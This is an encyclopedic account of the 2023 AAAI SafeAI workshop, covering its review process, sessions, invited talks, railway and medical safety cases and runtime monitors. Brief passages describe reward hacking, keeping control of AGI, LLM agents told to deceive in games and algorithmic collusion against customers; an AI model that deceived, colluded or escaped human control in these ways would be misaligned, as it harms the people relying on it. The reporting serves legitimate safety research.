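# SafeAI 2023: the fifth AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety

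## What the workshop was and how it was run

SafeAI 2023 was a workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, held on 13 and 14 February 2023 at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center in Washington, DC. It was one of 32 workshops at AAAI-23, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the fifth in a series that began in Honolulu in January 2019. The programme had 28 papers, two panels and two invited talks. It brought together engineers who have to show that a train, a car, an aircraft or a medical device is safe enough to use, and researchers who study machine learning and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

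*The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a four-page preface to the proceedings, summarises the programme and is the main record of the event. AAAI also published a report on its 2023 workshops, by Bajaj, Kumar and colleagues, but its entry on SafeAI repeats the call for papers and does not describe the event. Neither document gives an attendance figure or describes the debates.

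### The premise and the call for papers

The organisers believed that safety should be part of an AI system's design, not an option added later. They argued in the SafeAI call for papers that people who build such systems face differing levels of safety, ethical standards and degrees of legal liability, and so have to make trade-offs. Nobody can judge those trade-offs by looking at the technology alone. For example, if engineers make a car's automatic pedestrian braking very sensitive, the car brakes for shadows and can be hit from behind; if they make it less sensitive, the car sometimes fails to brake for a person. Setting the threshold therefore raises technical and ethical questions, as well as the question of who pays after a crash. The organisers wanted to treat AI research and safety engineering as parts of one larger discipline that includes ethics and law.

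The call put eight questions to authors:

- What do existing methods for making AI and machine learning safe achieve, and where are the gaps?
- How can engineers build software architectures that deserve trust?
- How can AI systems be more ethically aligned?
- What does safe interaction between people and machines require?
- What has industry learned?
- How can one evaluate AI systems by their risks and vulnerabilities?
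- What new technical visions and paradigms does the field need?
- How do a system's capability and generality, and trade-offs with performance, affect safety?

The preface to the 2021 edition contains the same eight questions in almost the same words. The organisers' list of 18 suggested topics shows the workshop's intended range more clearly. It includes certification standards, runtime monitoring and experience from health care and the car industry, as well as subjects from alignment research: corrigibility (building systems that people can still correct or shut down), reward hacking (a system earning a high score in a way its designers did not want) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is too much or too hard for people to check directly).

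### Five terms

A machine learning component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. In the self-braking car, the code that operates the brakes is ordinary software, while the pedestrian detector is a machine learning component. Engineers showed it many labelled images, and an algorithm adjusted the detector's internal numbers until its answers mostly matched the labels. This makes the detector difficult for safety engineers to check, because they are used to comparing software line by line with a written specification. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and engineers cannot read the detector's numbers as they would read code.

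A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the car, the top claim might be that it stops for pedestrians on city streets, in daylight, at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Smaller claims would support it (the detector finds people early enough, the brakes respond in time, a dirty camera triggers a warning), each backed by test results or analysis. The stated limits are part of the claim, so a safety case for daylight doesn't show that the car is safe at night.

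Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when something disturbs its inputs or training data. The disturbance can be accidental, such as a raindrop on a camera lens, or deliberate, such as a patterned sticker designed to hide its wearer from a detector. Deliberate disturbances are usually harder to withstand because the attacker looks for the model's weakest point.

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. For example, a detector trained on summer photographs may do badly on images of snow, even if they are sharp and uncorrupted. Because the detector still returns an answer for every image, the failure can go unnoticed.

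Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The total is commonly r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A warehouse robot might gain a point for each parcel it delivers and lose a little for each second it takes. This approach has two obvious safety problems. A real robot will make mistakes around shelves and people while it learns. And if the reward is based only on deliveries and time, the robot may learn to pass dangerously close to workers, since there is no penalty for doing so.

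### Organisers and programme committee

The organisers of the 2023 edition were Gabriel Pedroza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute for digital systems; Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool; Xin Cynthia Chen of ETH Zurich; and Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University. The steering committee consisted of José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València; Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace and defence company Lockheed Martin; Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology; and John McDermid of the University of York. Huang, Hernández-Orallo and Castillo-Effen had been among the editors of the first volume in 2019.

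A programme committee of 53 members reviewed the papers. Going by the affiliations in the preface, 21 worked at universities (one of them also at IBM), 17 at companies, 14 at research institutes and public laboratories, and one at a European Union partnership that funds electronics research. The car industry was the best represented, with one member each from Renault, BMW, Audi, the suppliers DENSO and Valeo, and the self-driving company Argo AI. Airbus, Thales, NVIDIA, Intel and Huawei were also represented.

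Certification was much less well represented on the committee. Agnes Delaborde of LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, was the only member from a testing body, and there were none from aviation, rail or medical regulators. There were also none from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, although Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind had served on the 2021 committee. The reviewers therefore knew a great deal about building systems that need outside approval, but had less direct experience of approving them or of building the large general-purpose models that were about to dominate public discussion.

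### From 48 submissions to 28 papers

Authors could submit a full technical paper of seven to nine pages, a position paper of five to seven pages, or a one-page proposal for a talk without a paper. Abstracts were due on 4 November 2022 and full manuscripts on 11 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, when the research was already done but authors still had until 15 December to submit final versions. No title in the programme mentions a chatbot or a large language model.

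Review was single-blind, so reviewers were anonymous but could see authors' names unless the authors chose to hide them. At least two committee members read each paper. The committee accepted 17 of the 48 submissions (35%) as full papers and another 11 as posters, for an overall acceptance rate of 58%. The programme contains no talks from the one-page proposals.

Selection was fairly light, with only two reviews per paper and more than half of the submissions accepted. Readers can infer little more from acceptance than that two informed people found a paper worth discussing. The community was also small enough for reviewers and authors to overlap. Committee members wrote or co-wrote five of the 28 papers, and Pedroza co-wrote one of those five. Such overlap is common at specialist workshops, but Pedroza and colleagues do not describe how they handled it.

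### Nine sessions and a built-in critic

The accepted papers filled nine thematic sessions, five for full papers and four for posters, which the programme lists as short presentations.

| Session | Subject | Full papers | Short presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning, explainability, accuracy and policy alignment | 3 | |
| 2 | Safety assessment of AI-enabled systems | | 3 |
| 3 | Assurance cases and datasets for safety-critical uses | 3 | |
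| 4 | Robustness and the detection of attacks | | 2 |
| 5 | Failure causes, assurance and verification | 3 | |
| 6 | Robustness against adversarial attacks | 4 | |
| 7 | Robustness in deep reinforcement learning | 4 | |
| 8 | Unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty | | 3 |
| 9 | Methods for assessing safety | | 3 |
| Total | | 17 | 11 |

Full papers got ten minutes each and short presentations got five. The 28 talks add up to three hours and 45 minutes, which is not much for a two-day meeting. The organisers wanted to leave time for debate. Their call for the 2021 edition, on CPS-VO's *SafeAI 2021* page, promised more of it to keep people engaged through the day.

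Each session had three roles. The chair introduced the speakers, kept time and moderated questions. The presenters gave their talks and then joined a panel. The discussant gave a critical review of the session's papers between the talks and the open debate, so someone had to come with criticism prepared, whereas most workshops rely on the audience for it. The 2022 timetable, in SafeAI's *Program*, gives an idea of how the time was divided. A session with four papers ran for 70 minutes and had two or three discussants. At ten minutes a talk, that leaves half an hour for criticism and reply.

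The organisers knew that reviewing across fields could turn unpleasant, for example when a railway engineer and a machine learning theorist review each other's work. In their opening slides for 2020, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned that with so many perspectives in the room, people could harshly criticise any paper, since almost everyone would have missed something important. They still asked the audience to be critical, but constructive.

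The two invited panels and two invited talks were separate from these sessions. Stuart Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg were on one panel, and Fateh Kaakai, Souhaiel Khalfaoui and Augustin Lemesle were on the other. Martin Rothfelder and Vincent Conitzer gave the talks.

The workshop chairs voted on the best paper award during the event, choosing from the papers with the best review scores, according to SafeAI's *Best Paper Award* page. (In 2020 and 2021, the opening slides included an invitation to vote through an online poll.) Matthias König, Annelot Bosman, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn won for comparing tools that try to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer.

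### The proceedings

The papers came out on 28 April 2023, ten weeks after the workshop, as volume 3381 of CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series for computer science workshops. Authors kept their copyright and released their papers under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone reuse the text with credit. Because publication there is permanent, the organisers let authors leave out accepted papers, an option that matters to people who hope to publish a longer version elsewhere. Final versions were due in mid-December, so the volume mostly shows what authors thought before the discussants commented on their papers.

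### The series before and after 2023

The first edition took place on 27 January 2019 and had 22 papers, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which helped to organise the workshop. Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020) give fuller figures for 2020 in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) do so for 2021 in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, and Aha, Alderucci and colleagues do so for 2022.

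| Year | Place | Length | Submissions | Full papers | Talks | Posters | Full-paper rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | New York | 1 day | 45 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 29% | 67% |
| 2021 | Online | 1 day | 44 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 29.5% | 56.8% |
| 2022 | Online | 1½ days | 53 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 34.0% | 62.3% |
| 2023 | Washington, DC | 2 days | 48 | 17 | 0 | 11 | 35% | 58% |

SafeAI 2023 received five fewer submissions than the year before, and the number of papers hardly changed. But it was the first edition in three years at a physical venue, and the longest of these four. It gave short papers their own sessions and five minutes each, while posters in 2021 and 2022 had two-minute pitches.

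It also appears to have been the last SafeAI at AAAI. In January 2026 the series home page, SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still advertised the 2023 edition. AAAI's 2025 conference did host a separate workshop on datasets and evaluators for AI safety, which MLCommons described.

The people behind SafeAI continued their work at a different conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). On 21 and 22 August 2023, six months after Washington, they held a joint workshop in Macau on AI safety and safe reinforcement learning. All eight SafeAI 2023 organisers and steering members are among the fourteen editors of its proceedings, CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (2023). The same eight edited the next workshop's papers, from Jeju, South Korea, on 4 August 2024. The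 call for papers for that workshop, on the submission site EasyChair, added a question about how to safeguard generative AI and large language models.

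## The invited panels and talks

Announcements and abstracts for the two panels and two talks are on the workshop's website. They show what the organisers asked the speakers to address, but the speakers' publications are a better guide to their views.

### Russell and Zhu on artificial general intelligence

According to SafeAI's *Distinctive Voices* page, Stuart Russell and Song-Chun Zhu were to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how to align it. AGI usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Zhu, a computer vision researcher, moved from Los Angeles to Beijing in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The moderator, Mark Nitzberg, was executive director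 of Russell's centre. No recording or account of the discussion appears to be public.

Russell (2023) set out his position five months later in written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. He wrote that his research was about how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than humans. He thought that safe AGI would bring enormous benefits and that investment would keep growing as AGI got closer. But he also thought that nobody understood how to control such a system, so building one could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. He wanted regulators to set basic safety requirements and take products that violated them off the market.

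In the abstract of an earlier talk, which the blog New Savanna posted as *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell called for a fundamental change of direction in AI research. He argued that developers should stop building systems that optimise arbitrary objectives and learn to build beneficial ones. For example, making the warehouse robot that earns points only for speed more capable would just make it better at pursuing the wrong objective. Russell also co-wrote a workshop paper on reward learning, in which a system infers from human feedback what it should pursue.

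Zhu's position at the time is harder to establish. On the institute's website, he described BIGAI's work as a search for a unified theory of AI, along with realistic simulations. He was also one of 24 authors of a survey that came out eight months after the panel. In that survey, *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) warned that the risks of misalignment grow as AI systems become more capable. Russell would probably have agreed. But a survey with 24 authors is weak evidence of what one of them thinks, and this one doesn't show how dangerous Zhu expected AGI to be, or how soon he expected it. The visible difference between the two was in their priorities, as Russell's centre studied how to keep AGI under control while Zhu's institute was trying to build it.

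### Conitzer on cooperation between AI agents

Vincent Conitzer, who directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a problem that remains even if researchers succeed in aligning each AI system. His abstract on SafeAI's *Speakers* page is the same as that of *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a paper at the main AAAI conference that week. In the abstract, Conitzer and Oesterheld argued that AI agents whose goals almost match ours can still produce a terrible result when they interact.

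In their example, two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The service's overall quality is the lower of the two levels, and people care only about that. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 points for choosing the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so each has a reason to undercut the other. The same is true at every level down to 0, where each agent gets 2 and people get a worthless service. With a finer quality scale, this happens even if the bonus is tiny.

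Simple algorithms have already caused similar problems. In a shorter talk that December, also called *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) described two Amazon sellers of the same book. One automatically set its price just below its competitor's, and the other charged about 1.27 times its competitor's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter, so one price reached $24 million before someone intervened.

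Conitzer and Oesterheld used the Prisoner's Dilemma to look for ways out. Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff, then B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

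People often cooperate in the dilemma because they expect to meet again. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is one third or more. But some games happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld gave nuclear war as an example.

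Software offers other possibilities, because people can copy a program, run it in a simulation or read its code. An agent that faces a near-copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, so the likely outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action, so it recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Philosophers have argued about this conflict since 1969, and Conitzer and Oesterheld did not try to settle it.

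Simulation can make an agent unsure whether its situation is real. In the trust game, the first player may send the second $10, which is tripled to $30, and the second decides how much to send back. A selfish second player would keep it all, so a sensible first player sends nothing. But an AI agent that has received $30 might be in a simulation that the first player is running as a test. If so, it should send back a good share, so that the first player will trust it with real money. Its best choice depends on how likely it is to be in the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate this probability.

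The clearest result comes from letting programs read each other's code. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. Both people submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, so each person gets 3. If one person switches to a different program, the other person's program defects, and the one who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though there is no second round in which to punish defection.

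The weakness is that the two programs have to match exactly. In 2019, Oesterheld had proposed a program that doesn't need an exact match. With 1% probability it simply cooperates; otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When it plays against itself, this starts a chain of simulations within simulations. Each simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain is about 100 simulations long on average, and each program then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated. If a rival program cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99p, and the rival's expected payoff is 1.03 + 1.97p. The rival therefore does best by always cooperating, which gets it 3, while always defecting gets it 1.03.

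Conitzer and Oesterheld pointed out several limits to this work. The players are the people who submit the programs, so it gives little guidance on how an AI agent should reason or learn for itself. In experiments, standard learning algorithms tended to settle on mutual defection even when a cooperative equilibrium existed. When there are many equilibria, the agents also have to settle on the same one. Cooperation can also be harmful, as when pricing algorithms collude against customers. In the December talk, Conitzer called the code-reading idea "very theoretical and probably very brittle".

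Later theory dealt with some of that brittleness. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) studied programs that run their opponents' code. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, even if their code looks different. They can also sustain many more outcomes than the 2019 program, but Cooper and colleagues proved that they can't sustain every outcome that code comparison allows unless they share a source of random numbers. Another difficulty came up in Daniel Filan's interview with Oesterheld, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). The 2019 program cooperates even with an opponent that always cooperates, when defecting would earn 4 instead of 3.

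Researchers have since tested these ideas on agents that use large language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had a model write programs that could read each other's code. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas. The two remedies that worked best were contracts that pay players for cooperating and a mediator that can play on their behalf.

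Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested the argument about copies more directly in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They told nine models how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels. Each setting had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough. More worryingly, the Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were random noise, so anyone who can feed such a model a false score might be able to exploit it.

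### Rothfelder on driverless regional trains

Martin Rothfelder of Siemens discussed how to get a machine learning component approved for use on a railway. The talk was about safe.trAIn, a project with German government funding that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Rothfelder headed a research group on dependability and had long experience assessing safety-relevant train software.

Driverless metros already run in cities such as Nuremberg, where the surroundings are fairly controlled. A regional train runs through open country, where people, cars and fallen trees can end up on the track. Without a driver, the train has to detect them itself. The project's engineers thought that only machine learning could do this. However, according to Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, the main railway safety standard does not cover how to develop machine learning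 models or show that they are safe. A newer software standard discusses AI only in general terms, in an annex. Developers could measure a detector's accuracy, but they had no accepted way to use that measurement to prove safety to an assessor.

Rothfelder's abstract listed five aspects of an AI model that the project would examine: robustness, performance, uncertainty, transparency and out-of-distribution detection. This means the detector should find obstacles reliably, including in fog or rain, and indicate how likely each detection is to be correct. Engineers should be able to examine the reasons for its output, and it should recognise when an object is unlike anything in its training data.

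The overall target was to be as good as a human driver. In *safe.trAIn*, a set of Siemens slides, Zeller (2025) translated this into missing no more than about 1% of obstacles. The engineers counted failures per obstacle instead of per hour because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. This also makes the target hard to check on a real railway. Even if the detector missed nothing, it would take about 300 independent and representative encounters to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%.

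The project therefore combined several kinds of evidence. The system used both cameras and laser sensors, and detectors with and without AI, so that one could catch what another missed. Engineers tested it with real and simulated data, examined which parts of an image influenced its output, and built monitors to raise an alarm during operation. One monitor correctly flagged a shopping trolley as outside the conditions the system was designed for.

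To organise the safety case, the team listed 22 weaknesses typical of AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. For each, engineers had to work out what it meant for this train, set a requirement they could check, and collect evidence that the system met it. Choosing the threshold for a requirement was the difficult step. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledged that it often takes expert judgement, because it may be unclear how a given weakness affects the safety of the whole train.

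They reported that existing methods could deal with many of the 22. But the team could not show that results from simulated images carry over to real ones, or that the detector was reliable in unusual situations. It also had not shown that uncertainty was under control, although Rothfelder's abstract had listed this as a topic. The first two gaps make each other worse because nobody can safely stage hundreds of near-collisions with children on a track. Engineers therefore need simulation most for the rare cases where they have the least real data to check it against.

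TÜV NORD, a German testing and certification company, assessed a sample safety case for the project. In its final report, *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the company concluded that the approach seemed suitable in principle but needed more complete and thorough work in many places. The system did not achieve the required detection range of 600 metres, which matters because trains take so long to stop. The evidence was also less mature than for conventional software. Nobody had examined whether the software tools used for training were reliable enough, even though a fault in them could cause a hard-to-find fault in the detector. TÜV NORD added that approving such a system depends more on individual expert judgement, and less on checking compliance with rules, than approving a conventional one.

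DIN, the German standards body, was more positive. In its final report, *Safe.trAIn*, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) credited the project with creating the prerequisites for driverless regional trains. That seems generous given TÜV NORD's findings. The project did produce two published specifications, described on DIN's *Safe.trAIn* page. One defines terms for AI in railways, and the other gives engineers a common way to describe the conditions in which a driverless train is meant to operate. A safety case needs both, but neither provides a way to get a driverless train approved.

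### The Confiance.ai panel

Confiance.ai was a French programme to build a software platform for engineering trustworthy AI in several industries, with a budget of €45 million over four years. SafeAI's *Panel Discussion* page described it as the largest initiative of its kind in Europe. Nine companies took part: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. They worked with the technology research institutes SystemX and Saint Exupéry and the public research organisations Inria and CEA. About fifteen academic laboratories and a similar number of start-ups joined later.

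The programme had already run a 90-minute session at the 2022 workshop. SafeAI's *Confiance.ai* page for that session lists the problems the programme was working on, including data quality, robustness, explainability, certification and maintenance. The talks ranged from whether anyone can measure trust to how to forecast customer demand at Air Liquide. That range shows how hard it is to build one platform for everybody. A bad forecast costs a gas supplier money, while a bad detection in a car or an aircraft can kill people. Shared tools can help engineers in every industry collect evidence, but the amount they need depends on the use.

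The 2023 panel was to review the programme's first two years. The organisers asked the panellists to discuss the obstacles to trustworthy AI in critical systems, including problems with explainability, dependability and robustness, and the breakthroughs they expected. Fateh Kaakai, a safety engineer at Thales, also co-chaired a group working on aviation standards for AI. Souhaiel Khalfaoui was responsible for AI methods at the car parts supplier Valeo and co-wrote a workshop paper on assessing trustworthiness. Augustin Lemesle of CEA was the lead developer of PyRAT, which verifies properties of neural networks mathematically, and AIMOS, which does metamorphic testing. Metamorphic testing checks that a model's answers change, or stay the same, as they should when someone alters the input in a known way.

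The three panellists were well placed to describe the practical difficulties. But they all worked for members of the programme, as did Gabriel Pedroza, one of the workshop's organisers. The paper sessions had discussants, but the announcement for this panel named none. It also named nobody from an authority that would have to approve the resulting systems.

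## Papers on showing that a system is safe

Half of the workshop's 28 papers were about how to justify trust in a machine learning component, before it goes into service or while people are using it. Two of them built on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York for developing a safety case alongside the component.

### How AMLAS works

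AMLAS has six stages. At each one, engineers collect evidence and fit it into a template for that part of the safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explained the stages in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using the example of a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car with numbers that are only illustrative.

1. **Scope.** Engineers work out what the car needs from the detector. It must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. It may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
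2. **Requirements.** They translate this into scores that machine learning developers use. Here, the detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. Mean average precision combines how reliably a detector finds objects with how accurately it draws boxes around them.
3. **Data.** They decide what images the detector needs and check that the collection is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example uses German photographs, so staff remove signs that don't exist on British roads. They also add synthetic images because there are too few of heavy rain.
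4. **Learning.** Developers train many candidate models, record the reason for each design choice and select one that passes their internal tests.
5. **Verification.** Testers try the model on images that the developers did not use, with extra weight on difficult but realistic cases.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers repeat the tests on the car's own hardware. Its small computer may need a compressed version of the model, which can be less accurate.

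Translating safety requirements into scores is difficult, as the safe.trAIn engineers also found. Each stop sign appears in many frames, so a car can miss some frames and still detect every sign. But a car that finds stop signs in 95% of frames could pass one sign in 20 without ever detecting it if the missed frames all belong to the same few signs. Paterson and colleagues warned that one threshold is rarely enough, although their own example uses one. They listed how to choose precise metrics as an open question.

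Engineers have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system, a satellite wildfire alarm, software that recommends treatment for sepsis, and a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Once the cancer tool was in use, they found hazards they had missed at the design stage, such as the tool making a correct diagnosis but marking too little of the diseased tissue. These applications show that teams can follow the method and produce a safety case, but not yet that systems with such a case cause less harm.

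AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, using a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding.

### A safety case for an artificial pancreas

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) adapts the York templates to an artificial pancreas, a device for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies produce little or no insulin. The device measures blood glucose, predicts its future level and pumps in insulin to keep it between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low. Four such systems were already on sale. One of them predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead with simple linear regression, which is much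 easier to inspect than the deep neural network that Bagheri and colleagues trained.

The paper divides the safety argument into two parts. The first has to show that the dosing algorithm is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and the second that the predictions are accurate. The paper develops only the second part.

Part of that argument is a limit that medical experts would set on the network's average error. A low average error isn't enough, because people usually inject insulin when they eat, and a network could learn from their records to associate insulin with rising glucose. It might then predict well on ordinary days but give wrong predictions to a controller that uses it to compare doses. Bagheri and colleagues added requirements from physiology: insulin must lower the predicted glucose, a meal must raise it, both effects must come after a realistic delay, and glucose can't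 change faster than is possible in the body. They checked such properties with formal verification, which can prove that a property holds for a range of inputs.

They also marked the points in the safety case where engineers must decide whether a claim is about one patient or a population. People differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, so a predictor that works well across a population could still be dangerous for someone with an unusual response.

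In their safety case, Bagheri and colleagues assumed that the sensors and pump were safe and that medical professionals had reviewed the dosing requirements, and they did not develop the argument for integrating the predictor into the device. The assumption about medical review is weak. As printed, one requirement has the controller infuse additional insulin while glucose is below its target, which would lower it further. This was probably meant to be something the controller must never do. A clinician should catch this kind of mistake, and the top claim of the safety case depends on somebody having done so.

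### Keeping the case valid after retraining

A safety case can also become invalid when developers retrain the model, which they may want to do because they have more data or because conditions have changed. The evidence in the case is about the old model, and nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the new one. Under current practice, engineers would have to repeat all six stages of AMLAS, which is expensive enough to discourage updates that would make the system safer.

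*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, proposed a three-step process for reusing part of the old assurance case. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only some of its layers.

The first is to build monitors from the assumptions in the safety case. In their example, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and one assumption is that the system encounters a certain kind of object once every ten hours. If 13% of encounters lead to an error, an error occurs about every 77 hours. If encounters rose to one an hour, an error would occur about every eight hours, even though the classifier's accuracy hadn't changed. A monitor can count how often the classifier reports the object and raise an alarm when the rate changes.

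With so few encounters, though, the alarm would be slow. Even if the rate doubled, it would take about 100 hours to see 20 encounters instead of the ten the engineers expected. The monitor also relies on the classifier's own output, so a rise in the number of objects could go unnoticed if the classifier began to miss more of them.

Detecting errors directly is harder because a system in use rarely has the correct answers to compare with, so Picardi and colleagues suggested using other information. If a car's camera reports a 30 mph sign while its satellite positioning places it on a British motorway, the report is probably wrong. Engineers can also watch for symptoms of errors, such as frequent emergency stops.

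In the second step, after a monitor raises an alarm, people work out which parts of the safety case the change affects. Retraining is not always necessary. For example, if a speech recogniser trained on adult voices starts to receive children's voices, its operator could restrict it to adults and narrow the claim in the safety case. Otherwise, developers retrain it using a method that limits how much of the safety case they have to redo.

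In the third step, developers retrain the model and engineers repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS. They would have to justify the new recordings and their labels, but might not need to reassess the old data or the fixed layers. They then update the monitors to match the new case.

This last saving is the most doubtful part of the proposal. A network's answer depends on all its layers, so retraining the last few can change its answers to old inputs as well as new ones. Engineers would at least have to repeat the old tests, even if they didn't have to justify the old data again.

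Picardi and colleagues did not test the process, and they acknowledged that each step has an unsolved problem. Many conditions can change together, which makes it hard to identify the combinations that matter. Developers have no guidance on whether to gather data, relabel it or restrict the system's use. Picardi and colleagues also had no strategy yet for assuring a model that developers retrain in parts, although this is the main benefit the idea is meant to offer.

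The York group and colleagues at Oxford later tested a way to build the monitors in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024). They started with a classifier that read 98% of speed-limit signs correctly, added haze and blur to 4,110 test images in 25 combinations, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination. They counted conditions as normal if accuracy was above 70%. If it was between 40% and 70%, the car should slow down, and if it was below 40%, the car should stop driving itself. They then trained a second network to assign images to these three classes, and it was right 92% of the time.

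That is much better than always answering "normal", which would have been right 60% of the time. But all images with the same haze and blur got the same label, so the monitor learned to recognise bad conditions, not individual mistakes. The researchers split the images into training and test sets after making the degraded copies, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both. Vardal and colleagues called the experiments initial and said they needed more realistic ones. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still described the wider work on assurance throughout a system's life as ongoing.

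### Drift, uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

Other workshop papers offered signals that such monitors might use. Maxime Fuccellaro, Laurent Simon and Akka Zemmari wrote about a drift detector designed to spot changes in incoming data with high accuracy and few false alarms (dblp, *SafeAI@AAAI 2023*, 2023). Fateh Kaakai, who was on the Confiance.ai panel, and Paul-Marie Raffi wrote about monitoring AI models over several timescales. A camera fault can appear within seconds, while a change in traffic may take months.

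Fabio Arnez, Ansgar Radermacher and François Terrier used uncertainty in a neural network's latent space, its internal representation of an input, to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Tian Tan, Carlos Huertas and Qi Zhao estimated uncertainty for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. Axel Brando and colleagues proposed standardising how engineers describe the sources of uncertainty in deep learning. Without a common description, two suppliers could each report a 5% uncertainty and mean different things.

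Eilers, Burton and colleagues studied reinforcement learning agents, which choose an action even in unfamiliar situations. They estimated uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The models may disagree because the situation is unfamiliar or because there are two good choices, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Eilers and colleagues reported that their method could distinguish these cases, so the agent need not stop whenever it has more than one good choice. Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also worked on how to justify trust in agents that estimate their own uncertainty.

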